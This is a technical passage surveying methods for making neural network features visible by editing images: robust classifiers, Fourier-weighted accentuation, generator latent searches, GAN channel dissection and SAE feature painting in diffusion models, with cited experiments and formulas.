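Amplifying a robust network's features makes them visible, so researchers have used the amplified images to explain features to other people. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) wanted to know which features of each ImageNet class belong to the object and which only accompany it. For each class, they took the five coordinates of a robust ResNet-50 that contributed most to the class score. They then showed annotators the five photographs that activated each coordinate most, heat maps of where it was active, and versions of the photographs with the feature exaggerated.

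They made the exaggerated versions with a "feature attack", which maximises the chosen coordinate by gradient ascent over the whole image, without a mask. It used 25 steps of size 40 and limited the total change to 500. These settings are far more aggressive than those for the edits described so far, because the aim was to make the feature obvious and the original photograph did not need to be preserved. A heat map can show that a coordinate responds to the area behind a marmot. The feature attack can then fill that area with more of whatever the coordinate detects, which in one of their examples was probably mountains.

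Five annotators judged each of the 5,000 class-feature pairs. By majority vote, the feature was part of the object in 4,370 pairs and "spurious" in the other 630, meaning that it belonged to the background or to a separate object. The mountain feature was spurious for "marmot" and "Alpine ibex", but essential for "volcano" and "valley". The annotators always saw the photographs, heat maps and feature attacks together, so the study doesn't show how much the feature attacks contributed to their judgements.

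The 630 spurious features point to a problem that robust training can't solve. Robust training discourages a network from using evidence that people can't see, but a mountain or a blue sky is easy to see, and a change of length 3 won't remove it from a photograph. If the background predicts the class, robust training doesn't discourage the network from using it.

Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras. Their successful versions limited the total length of the change to each image during training, with a radius of 5. Another version, which limited the largest change to any single pixel value, apparently associated "horse" with "blue sky". Raising its horse score changed the sky instead of giving the animal a plain coat. They attributed this to the simplicity of the task, since a network can separate two classes using the background, and suggested training on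 richer datasets.

A mask on the animal would keep the sky unchanged, but it wouldn't correct what the network had learned. The optimiser might paint blue on the zebra's flank. This edit wouldn't produce a picture of a horse, but it can be useful for research because it exposes the wrong association.

Robust training may even make such associations stronger. Singla and colleagues added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compared the accuracies. With A_o for accuracy when the object stays clean, A_b for accuracy when the background stays clean, and ā for their average, they computed

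(A_o − A_b) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so a network doesn't score lower just because it handles noise well everywhere. A higher value means more dependence on the object. Standard ResNets averaged 0.44 and robust ones 0.38. The ResNet-50 results suggest that the strength of the robust training matters, since the standard network scored 0.46, a robust one with radius 1 scored 0.48, and one with radius 3 scored 0.31. A researcher who picks the usual radius of 3 to get visible edits may therefore get a network that depends more on backgrounds.

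### Why the gradients look meaningful

The original argument explained why invisible changes stop working, but not why the visible ones resemble real stripes or limbs. Recent papers mostly try to explain this through the geometry of images. Realistic photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and this part is called the image manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of how attackers reconstruct faces from a trained network, summarises an explanation that Srinivas and colleagues proposed in 2023. They proposed that a gradient looks meaningful when it lies along the part of the manifold that matters for the task, and that robust training concentrates gradients there. A step along such a gradient changes a face into another plausible face instead of adding noise. The 2026 study's own attacks produced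 a result that is consistent with this explanation, because with robust networks the gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives a complementary reason, which is that robust training constrains a classifier's gradients more than ordinary training does. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that number depends on the image, it changes the gradient of every score. Ordinary training therefore does little to make the gradients meaningful. Robust training uses the gradients to find the worst change to each photograph, so they directly affect the loss. The geometric account is still needed to explain why the constrained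 gradients look like parts of objects.

Measurements by Salvatore and colleagues support the geometric account but also show that robust training only partly solves the problem. Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that resisted attacks better had lower d, but even the most robust had a d of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable images when optimising from noise, and only for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images still produced only noise. This test is harder than painting on a photograph, because it starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so much of the starting noise may remain. Still, the results suggest that robustness is a matter of degree, and that a visible edit for one class or feature doesn't guarantee one for another.

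In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) started with a picture that strongly activated a class unit such as "cup". They then searched for pictures that differed from it as much as possible at a chosen layer but activated the unit similarly. Twenty-five participants tried to identify the object in these pictures from 12 options. When the search maximised pixel differences, participants recognised pictures from a robust ResNet-50 (radius 3) more often than those from a standard one. When it maximised differences in deeper layers, the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the robust network's advantage shrank.

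*MAME* (2025), which alters images to study human perception, and Tausani and colleagues report seemingly opposite results because they tested different things. *MAME* compared how clearly a change showed. Its examples show clear changes with a robust ResNet-50, while two differently trained versions of the same network failed to give clear changes, particularly in higher layers. Tausani and colleagues tested whether people could still name the object. An edit through a late layer of a robust network may well be visible and still make the horse harder to recognise.

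### What robust networks do in editing now

The 2019 paint tool used one robust classifier to supply the feature, the gradient and the picture's appearance. Recent work more often combines a robust network with an image generator, which makes the picture realistic. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier's gradients to guide a generative model towards a chosen class, because changes that raise a robust classifier's score for that class are more likely to be visible.

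In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) search for visible changes to a photograph that make a standard classifier give a different answer. Such methods need a measure of how much the picture has changed. Pixel distance matches human judgement poorly, and distance in a standard network's representation has the same blind spots as the network, so an optimiser can exploit it with invisible changes. Zaher and colleagues therefore measure distance with several layers of a robust network.

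The method represents a gradual edit as a series of inputs z_0, …, z_T to StyleGAN, a generator that turns each input into a picture. The first input reproduces the original photograph, and the last starts as a real example of the target class. The optimisation makes the steps between them small by minimising

E = ½ Σ_i Σ_k (w_k / δt) · ‖h_k(g(z_(i+1))) − h_k(g(z_i))‖²

Here g is the generator, h_k is the representation at layer k of the robust network, w_k keeps large layers from dominating, and δt is 1/T. Once the path is smooth, the method also adjusts its endpoint. It adds a loss that keeps the standard classifier's prediction at the target class, and repeatedly shortens the path to bring the endpoint closer to the original photograph. In tests on three image datasets, the method gave better results than earlier methods that used pixel distance or a standard network's features.

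This arrangement avoids a limitation of the paint tool, whose edits are evidence about the robust network, not about the more accurate standard networks people usually deploy. But its own edits cover the whole picture, and their appearance comes largely from StyleGAN. They can therefore show that a visible change alters the standard classifier's answer without showing that the classifier has learned every detail in the new picture.

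## Getting visible edits from ordinarily trained networks

Visible edits don't require a robust network. *Feature Accentuation* describes a way to get them from an ordinary one, without retraining it and without a second network to draw the picture. The method starts from a real photograph x_0 and uses gradient ascent to maximise

f_v(τ(x_z)) − λ ‖ f_k(τ(x_z)) − f_k(τ(x_0)) ‖, where x_z = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

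The optimiser adjusts z, a list of Fourier coefficients. Fixed weights w scale each coefficient, and the inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ turns the scaled coefficients into an image x_z. The transformation τ crops the image at random and adds noise. The first term is the feature's activation for the transformed image. The second term penalises the distance between the edited image and the original in the representation f_k at an early layer k, with the same transformation applied to both. Before each step, the optimiser averages the whole expression over 16 random transformations. The paper's experiments used 100 steps.

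### Adjusting waves instead of pixels

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with each coefficient setting the strength and position of one wave. The waves range from slow ones that rise and fall once across the picture to fast ones that alternate at every pixel. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that natural images contain mainly slow waves, while a network's gradient often has large components along fast ones. Plain pixel optimisation therefore tends to fill the image with fine noise.

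Fourier coefficients can produce any image that pixels can, so the switch doesn't rule out the noise, but it does change how quickly each wave grows. If g is the gradient for the pixels, one plain gradient step on z changes the image by

ε · F⁻¹(w² ⊙ F(g))

If w is 1 divided by the number of cycles across the picture, then w² is 1/4 for a wave with 2 cycles and 1/10,000 for one with 100. If the gradient is equally strong for both, the 2-cycle wave grows 2,500 times as fast. The experiments in *Feature Accentuation* used Adam, a form of gradient ascent that evens out the step sizes of different coefficients, which would bring the ratio closer to 50.

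The weights are essential because without them the transform only rotates the space of images, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it would on pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi's printed algorithm has no weights, so the smoothness of their pictures probably comes from random transformations or a detail left out of the printed version.

In a comparison on InceptionV1, pixel optimisation produced noise, while weighted Fourier optimisation produced visible, meaningful changes. MACO, a stricter method, keeps the strength of every Fourier wave in the photograph and changes only the waves' positions. Its results were slightly noisier and had less contrast. MACO also seems a poor choice for painting stripes on a plain horse, since stripes need stronger waves at one spacing.

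Fourier coefficients complicate the use of a mask, because each one affects every pixel. Multiplying their gradient by m would not protect the background. A researcher can instead assemble the picture from two parts:

x = m ⊙ F⁻¹(w ⊙ z) + (1 − m) ⊙ x_0

The pixels outside the flank then keep their original values, and the gradient reaches z only through the flank. *Feature Accentuation*, by contrast, optimises the whole image, then uses an attribution map to choose which parts of the result to display.

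### Random crops and noise

If the network always received the same view of the image, the optimiser could rely on patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the network's filters. Random crops move the image relative to the filters, so these patterns help little on average. Small crops made the added details sharper, but using only small crops scattered tiny, unrelated objects over the picture. Crops ranging from 5% to 99% of the image's size gave the most balanced results.

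The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In a real network, the gradient changes from one image to the next, and averaging it over noisy copies cancels some of the components that hold only for one exact image. The noise would have no effect on the gradient if the activation were a weighted sum of the pixels.

### Why the penalty uses an early layer

A λ near zero lets the edit spread over the whole picture, and a very high one prevents any visible change. *Feature Accentuation* measured the useful range between them for 50 random images in InceptionV1 and in VGG11, an older classifier. The range differed a lot between the two networks but only a little between images, so a researcher can usually find λ once for a given network and penalty layer, then reuse it. The step size also needs care, because large early steps can move the image so far from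 the photograph that it never returns.

A penalty on pixel differences gives poor results at any strength. For example, two plain grey images with values 0.50 and 0.52 are 0.02 · √N apart, where N is the number of values in each image. An image with stripes that alternate between 0.50 and 0.52 is only about 0.014 · √N from either of them. Yet to a person, the striped image looks the most different, because faint stripes are easier to see than a small difference in overall brightness. A pixel penalty therefore allows faint patterns all over the background. A penalty on the activations of a network's early layers discourages such patterns, because those layers detect edges and respond very differently to the striped image than to the plain ones.

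A penalty at a late layer has the opposite weakness. Late layers discard much of the detail in an image, and the penalty is zero for any change that doesn't affect them. The edited pictures had distortions and invented objects throughout.

For a local edit, a hard mask already protects the background, so the penalty mainly limits how much the flank can change. This may conflict with the aim of the edit, because the penalty is meant to exaggerate what is already in the photograph, while stripes on a brown horse are new and alter the early layers' edge responses. Accentuation can still add absent features. A photograph of an iguana changed substantially when the target was the "school bus" score. A researcher who wants to add something new will probably need a lower λ than one who wants to explain an existing response.

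### Do edited images activate a feature by a natural route?

A visible edit can still be misleading if it raises the feature's activation in a way that real photographs never do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small classifier to a network to distinguish photographs from synthetic images. They then wired a new unit to copy a feather unit when the input is a photograph and a doughnut unit when it is synthetic. Optimising an image for the new unit produces a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in real photographs. When they did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

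An ordinary network is unlikely to contain this exact circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimised images from noise for each class, then compared the activations at every layer with those for real photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. In these layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

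*Feature Accentuation* applies much the same test to edited photographs. It took 1,751 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes that InceptionV1 had classified correctly, and edited each one to raise the score of its own class. It then correlated each edited image's activations with those of other photographs from the class, excluding its own original. With a moderate λ, the edited images correlated more strongly with real photographs, on average, than the real photographs did with each other. With λ at zero, the activations moved away from those of natural images. With a large λ, the correlation stayed high in early layers but fell in later ones.

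This is an improvement over images optimised from noise, but the design favours accentuation. Each image started as a correctly classified photograph of the right class, and the penalty kept its early activations close to their starting values. An unedited photograph would also have matched the natural level. The correlation rose above that level, which is more informative because it means the edits moved the activations towards what is typical of the class.

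The test also covered only class scores, and only for classes already in the photograph. Painting stripes on a horse adds a feature that was absent, so the activations might behave differently. A researcher could check this by comparing patches on the edited flank with patches from photographs of real striped animals.

Even a good result there would leave some doubt. Geirhos and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient, because two images can produce similar activations overall while a few important units behave differently. The unit in their modified network depends on a single classifier unit, which would barely affect a correlation over thousands of activations.

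They also proved, more generally, that knowing which images maximise and minimise a unit, and its values for those images, isn't enough to predict its response to other images unless one already knows a lot about the unit. For example, a function of one pixel that is lowest at 0 and highest at 1 could take any value between those extremes at 0.5. Accentuation supports a narrower claim about how a feature responds near one photograph, but a single edited image still gives little information about the feature's response to other images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them.

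### What people learn from the pictures

*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether edited images help people predict a network's behaviour. For each of 50 randomly chosen units in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the experiment used a target image that activated the unit strongly but that the network represented very differently from the image that activated it most. Participants chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. Both were about equally similar to the target, but one activated the unit and the other didn't activate it at all.

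One group saw an accentuated version of the target, another saw the most-activating image from the dataset, and a control group got no explanation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

Accentuation improves accuracy only slightly, by 2.5 percentage points over a dataset example and 8.1 points over no explanation. People shown accentuations still got more than 40% of answers wrong, and for 17 units the group given no explanation did best or tied for best. The experiment also used images selected because a dataset example would explain them poorly, so the advantage over dataset examples might disappear for more typical images.

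The paper reports p = .021 from a two-sample t-test with 298 participants, though the three group sizes add up to 293. The test probably compared participants rather than units, because with standard errors near 5 across the 50 units, a difference of 2.5 points would be far from significant, and so would a difference of 8.1. If so, the result is evidence that other people would also benefit for these 50 units, but weaker evidence that the benefit extends to other units. The gain over dataset examples is about as small as the one Gu and colleagues measured when a language model answered the questions.

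### Trying the edits on real neurons

Experiments on monkeys test accentuation without relying on the network's own activations. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, an area that processes complex shapes such as faces, in two macaques. For each recording site, they used responses to 800 photographs to find a feature direction in a ResNet-50 whose activation predicted the neurons' firing. They did this with a standard and a robust version of the network, and the two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

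The researchers then accentuated 10 photographs along each direction, at 11 strengths that should lower or raise the firing by known amounts, and showed the edited images to the monkey the next day. In the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and measured firing was 0.855 for edits from the robust network and 0.470 for edits from the standard one. In the second, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. Each average covers only five sites, which the researchers selected for reliability in at least the first monkey.

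Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger study with a similar result. In tests with five macaques and ten networks, robust versions of a ResNet and a vision transformer controlled the neurons most consistently. Their edits changed shapes, while edits from the other networks mostly changed textures. Accentuation can therefore make an ordinary network's features visible, but a brain may not use those features. A picture can represent the network accurately even if the neuron responds weakly to it. The standard ResNet-50 may have predicted the firing of face neurons from hair and fur, in which case the edits showed this correctly.

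A direction can predict a neuron's response well and still fail to control it. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to fine detail, which varies little across natural images. Suppose a neuron responds only to a broad pattern, with weight 1, and the fitted direction correctly gives that pattern weight 1 but wrongly gives a fine pattern weight 3. If the fine pattern varies by only 0.1 between photographs while the broad one varies by 10, the mistake shifts predictions by about 0.3 and is easy to miss. But an edit moves along the fitted direction, so it consists mostly of the fine pattern. A step of length 1 raises the predicted response by √10, or about 3.2, but raises the neuron's actual response by only 0.32.

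The same error could affect any feature direction learned from photographs, including one for stripes. A direction that reliably detects stripes may still be a bad one to push an image along. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping accentuations closer to the range of natural images.

### Building the image from several resolutions

Other recent methods also try to keep noise out without a generator. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* replaces the Fourier coefficients with a stack of images at different resolutions. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write the picture as

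I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Each layer P_r is an image r pixels wide, with r running from 1 to 224. The method enlarges every layer to full size, adds them, and uses tanh to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. It optimises all the layers together, averaging over 32 shifted and noisy copies of the image at each step.

Fort and Whitaker don't have a complete theory of why this works, but part of the reason is that the gradient for the 1 × 1 layer is the sum of the gradients for all the pixels. If slightly brightening every pixel would improve the objective, the gradients add up and the layer changes quickly. If the change that would improve it alternates from pixel to pixel, they cancel. Broad changes therefore grow faster than fine ones, as they do with weighted Fourier coefficients.

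Their experiments targeted a whole representation from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Using random shifts, added noise and three CLIP networks gave some structure, and adding the stack of resolutions gave coherent pictures. The method could also start from a photograph and add snow or a volcano, or fill a masked area with a city skyline. Spelling out the caption in the picture could raise CLIP's score, so they added a term to discourage visible text.

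These are selected pictures with no measured success rate, and their quality varied between runs. Some CLIP networks produced much worse pictures for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker suggest using earlier layers for finer control but leave this to future work, so their results don't show whether the method can paint a single feature such as stripes. *SALVE* (2025) targets single SAE features, using an older method that randomly transforms the image and penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels.

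*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead changes the objective, adjusting an image until its activations have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. For each channel, the method sorts both sets of activations by size and penalises the squared difference between values of the same rank. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere has too many high activations, so its penalty is large. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target unit, which helps keep out irrelevant background.

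Each method made pictures of ImageNet classes, and the table shows how often a separate CLIP network ranked the correct class first. ViT-L-16 is a large vision transformer.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier optimisation | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| Matching distributions | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 64.8% |

In a study, 58 participants also rated the pictures from distribution matching higher and described them more accurately. All these pictures started from noise, which is harder than editing a photograph, so the low Fourier scores don't apply directly to accentuation. But most of the evidence for accentuation comes from InceptionV1, and it may work less well on newer networks. Matching distributions also brings in information from the reference photographs. If they all show zebras, the new stripes may copy a zebra's colours and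 spacing even if the feature responds to any stripes.

### Searching through a generator's images

A generator offers a stronger guarantee that the picture will look natural. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that optimises the generator's input h, a short list of numbers called a latent code, instead of the pixels:

h* = argmax_h [ a(G(h)) − R(h) ]

G is the generator, a is the activation in the studied network, and R is a penalty that keeps the code h within its usual range. In one version, h has 4,096 entries. The gradient passes from the studied network back through the generator, and a small step in h changes many pixels in a coordinated way. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce.

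Diffusion models make this possible for a wide range of subjects. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. With a suitable sampling method, the starting noise and the text input fully determine the final picture, so the gradient of a unit's activation can pass back through every denoising step to both inputs. To edit a photograph, the method first finds inputs that reproduce it, then adjusts them while a penalty protects the background. The edits indicated that one unit contributing to the class "fiddler crab" responded to sand. *DEXTER* (2025) restricts the search further by learning only a text prompt.

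Working inside a generator doesn't always prevent noise. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied Stable Diffusion's features by optimising the compressed image that it denoises. Unlike a GAN's latent code, this compressed image can take many values that don't correspond to natural pictures. Without a plausible starting image, optimisation produced fine noise for every channel they tested. Even with a plausible start, optimising single channels mostly gave unclear pictures. One picture raised its channel's activation to 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, but showed only a mixture of eyes, paws and fur. Optimising SAE features gave much clearer results, including human figures and roses. One SAE feature produced diagonal strokes, and the dataset images that activated it shared a diagonal layout that was hard to spot because their subjects varied.

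The main drawback of using a generator, such as StyleGAN in the edits by Zaher and colleagues, is that the picture reflects what the generator has learned as well as what the studied network has learned. Suppose a "stripes" feature responds to any alternation of black and white. A generator that has learned from photographs of zebras may draw curved stripes that narrow towards the belly, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the feature requires curved stripes. Nguyen and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both warn about this problem, and Prince and colleagues give it as a reason for using accentuation in their experiments with monkeys.

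The generator doesn't necessarily hide what the studied network learned. Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs with their colour channels swapped. Images made with a generator trained on normal photographs still showed the swapped colours. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network produce a caption about a bird sitting on a branch. The images they found showed branches without birds. When they removed the bird by hand from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

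Real photographs can provide the same kind of check without any manual editing. Augustin and colleagues generated stone bridges that a CLIP classifier labelled "steel arch bridge", then found real photographs of stone bridges that it mislabelled in the same way. A second generator can help when suitable photographs are hard to find. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* explains how Wang and Ponce used two generators to search for images that activate neurons in macaques. Some neurons' preferences are much easier than others to follow through a given generator's latent codes. A failed search may therefore mean only that the generator was a poor match for the feature.

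## Changing activations at chosen positions inside an image generator

Searching through a generator's latent codes takes many gradient steps. A more direct method is to pause the generator partway through, add the masked feature direction α · m_p · v to the activation at each patch p, and run the remaining layers to produce the image.

This method needs no gradients, because the addition happens during an ordinary run of the generator. The result also tends to look natural, since the remaining layers have learned to turn activations into realistic pictures and may give the new stripes shading and perspective that suit the horse. But the stripes' appearance depends on those layers as well as on v, and the edit tests what the generator has learned rather than what a recognition network has.

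The method also needs activations to edit. A generated picture already has them, but to edit a photograph, a researcher must first find an input that makes the generator reproduce it, a step called inversion. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020) reports that GANs rarely reproduce a photograph precisely and that the new pixels often don't fit the original after the edit. It addresses these problems by adapting the generator to the individual photograph.

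Edits can still go wrong when an inversion matches the image's pixels. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (2020) compares its inversion method with Image2StyleGAN, an earlier one that only tries to recover the pixel values. With the same kinds of edit, the Image2StyleGAN results usually had artefacts. The paper's explanation is that an input can reproduce the pixels without lying where the generator's learned directions have their usual meaning. The main experiments on regional edits avoid these problems by editing images that the generator made.

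### Switching objects off and on in a GAN

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators trained on one kind of scene each, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. They first looked for channels that track objects. For each channel, they enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the picture and marked the places where the activation exceeded a threshold. They compared the marked area with the output of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows. Their measure of agreement was intersection over union (IoU):

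IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. One channel in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In one 14-layer generator, the channels that matched objects were mostly in layers 4 to 7. The first layer had almost none, and channels from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

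Bau and colleagues also asked people to describe the 512 channels in one layer of a living-room generator. The annotators agreed on a word for 201 of them. The automatic method gave 154 of these a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. The method can only use labels that the segmentation network can output, so it had none for a channel that responded to white bars at the top and bottom of a picture.

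A channel that matches trees may not cause the generator to draw them. To test this, Bau and colleagues switched channels off at chosen positions by setting them to zero, and switched them on by setting them to their average value where the object is present. Both operations replace the old activations instead of adding to them. The effect on an object c is

δ = E[ s_c(x_on) ] − E[ s_c(x_off) ]

where s_c is the segmentation network's measure of how much of c appears at the edited positions, and E is the average over pictures and positions. Objects usually depend on several channels at once. Bau and colleagues therefore gave every channel a weight between 0 and 1, used gradient descent to find weights with a large effect and a small overall size, and kept the 20 channels with the highest weights.

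In conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs were harder to remove: they became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training photograph contains it, because the generator never learned to draw the scene without it. This explanation fits their examples, but they didn't test it by training a generator on conference rooms without chairs.

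The same operation can repair pictures. In about ten minutes, a person found 20 channels that were active on visible flaws. Switching them off improved FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the choice of channels.

### Where a door would not appear

Bau and colleagues then switched on 20 "door" channels at a single position in layer 4 of the church generator. The values were the same every time, but each new door had a size, orientation and style that suited its building. Sometimes an existing door grew instead. Doors appeared most readily where the wall already had a window or visible bricks, and none appeared in the sky or on trees.

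Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed to see where the signal disappeared. The small change at layer 4 grew through the following layers and peaked at layer 12. It had a larger effect on the final layers near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore amplify or suppress the same edit depending on its surroundings, but they couldn't explain how this happens.

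A failed edit is weak evidence that a direction doesn't represent a feature. If a researcher adds a stripes direction to a patch of sky and nothing happens, the direction may still represent stripes, but later layers may have suppressed it. A fairer test would add it in several places where stripes are plausible, such as an animal, a shirt and a curtain.

### Painting SAE features into a diffusion model

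In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to SAE features in SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into a picture in one to four denoising steps. Its denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid of activations and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry activations directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

The prompt enters this network through 11 transformer blocks. Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the four blocks that affected the picture most. Each SAE learned 5,120 features from its block's update (output minus input) at individual patches of a 16 × 16 grid.

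The SAEPaint editor lets a user choose a feature, draw a mask and set a strength. It then adds the feature's decoder direction to the block's update at the masked patches while the model generates the picture. The kind of change this produces depends strongly on the block.

| Block | Place in the U-Net | What its features mostly affect |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Shrinking half | Composition, including which objects appear and how the scene is framed |
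| mid.0 | Middle | Subtle changes that are hard to describe |
| up.0.0 | Enlarging half | Local details, such as a collar or the buttons on a suit |
| up.0.1 | Enlarging half, after up.0.0 | Colour, texture, lighting and style |

These descriptions come from looking at pictures after switching off whole blocks or changing single features. Features in up.0.0 seemed to need a suitable context, as the doors did in the churches. The up.0.1 block looks like the best place to start for stripes on a horse. Local changes to its features left the rest of the picture mostly unchanged, and reversing the sign often gave a visual opposite, such as orange instead of blue. Hamblin and colleagues found no visible relation of this kind in the late layers of a recognition network, so suppressing a feature may be easier to interpret in up.0.1, although the evidence comes from a handful of features.

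Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on one-step generation, but the features also worked with four steps and in the original Stable Diffusion XL with 25 steps. They also edited pictures from Flux-schnell, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. For this model, they trained an SAE on layer 18 and added the chosen direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards.

### Moving features from one picture to another

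To measure these effects, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". The model generates both pictures from the same starting noise, and a segmentation tool outlines the pig and the bunny. The test then transfers features from the pig to the bunny while the model regenerates the bunny picture.

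To choose the features, the benchmark ranks each one by

γ = s_pig / Σ s_pig − s_bunny / Σ s_bunny

where s is the feature's average activation inside the animal's outline and the sums run over all features. A feature that supplies 6% of the total activation in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.05. The edit adds the features with the highest scores and subtracts those with the lowest.

The tests cover nine kinds of edit, including changes of object, pose, colour, material and style. Surkov and colleagues started with 50 examples of each kind and kept the 20 to 47 in which the pictures showed the right things and the outlines were correct. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to measure how similar the edited picture was to the new prompt. They measured how much the edited picture differed from the original with LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's activations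 that follows human judgement better than pixel differences do.

For the same distance from the original image, editing SAE features matched the new prompt better than editing individual neurons or using a simpler method that transfers the block's entire update inside the outline. This held in every category except deleting an object. In one failed deletion, the object reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

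The simpler method was very effective, and the SAE edit approached its effectiveness as the number of transferred features grew. The main advantage of SAE features is therefore finer control, since a user can transfer a few visual properties instead of everything inside the mask. RIEBench measures LPIPS over the whole picture, so it doesn't show how much of the change stayed inside the mask.

The ranking selected up.0.1 most often for colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 for the other edits. It rarely selected down.2.1, although features from that block had strong effects in SAEPaint. This may be because the two pictures in the test had the same starting noise and almost the same prompt, so they probably shared much of their composition.

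### Guidance can cancel most of an edit

SDXL Turbo runs its denoising network once per step, but many diffusion models run it twice, once with the prompt and once without. This method, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between the two results so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

ε̃ = ε_c + ω · (ε_c − ε_∅)

Here ε_c is the network's prediction with the prompt (the conditional pass), ε_∅ is its prediction without one (the unconditional pass), and ω is the guidance scale.

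Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature to both the conditional and unconditional passes works badly. When they tried this with a "tiger texture" feature in Stable Diffusion XL, no tiger texture appeared, even at double strength. Adding the feature only to the conditional pass worked, but adding it to the conditional pass and subtracting it from the unconditional one worked best.

The formula suggests why. Suppose adding the feature changes either prediction by e, and subtracting it changes that prediction by −e. The table shows the resulting change in ε̃, with a typical guidance scale of 7.5 as an example.

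| Edit | Change in ε̃ | With ω = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add to both passes | e | e |
| Add to the conditional pass only | (1 + ω) · e | 8.5 e |
| Add to the conditional pass, subtract from the unconditional pass | (1 + 2ω) · e | 16 e |

When both predictions change by the same amount, the change cancels out of the difference in brackets, so guidance doesn't amplify it. Doubling the strength gives only 2e, far less than the 8.5e from editing the conditional pass alone. A much higher strength could match that in this simple model, but a real network isn't linear, and a very large addition may push its activations outside their usual range. Surkov and colleagues illustrate the finding with one feature, though the algebra gives a reason to expect it more widely.

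### When to make the edit

In a diffusion model with many steps, the researcher can also choose which steps an edit acts on. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, divided the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into an early stage (the first 40%), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final stage (the last 20%). They trained separate SAEs on activations from the first step, the middle and the end.

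They found that the layout forms very early. They could use the activations in the first step to predict where the objects would appear with an IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable yet. Prediction accuracy levelled off by the middle of the process.

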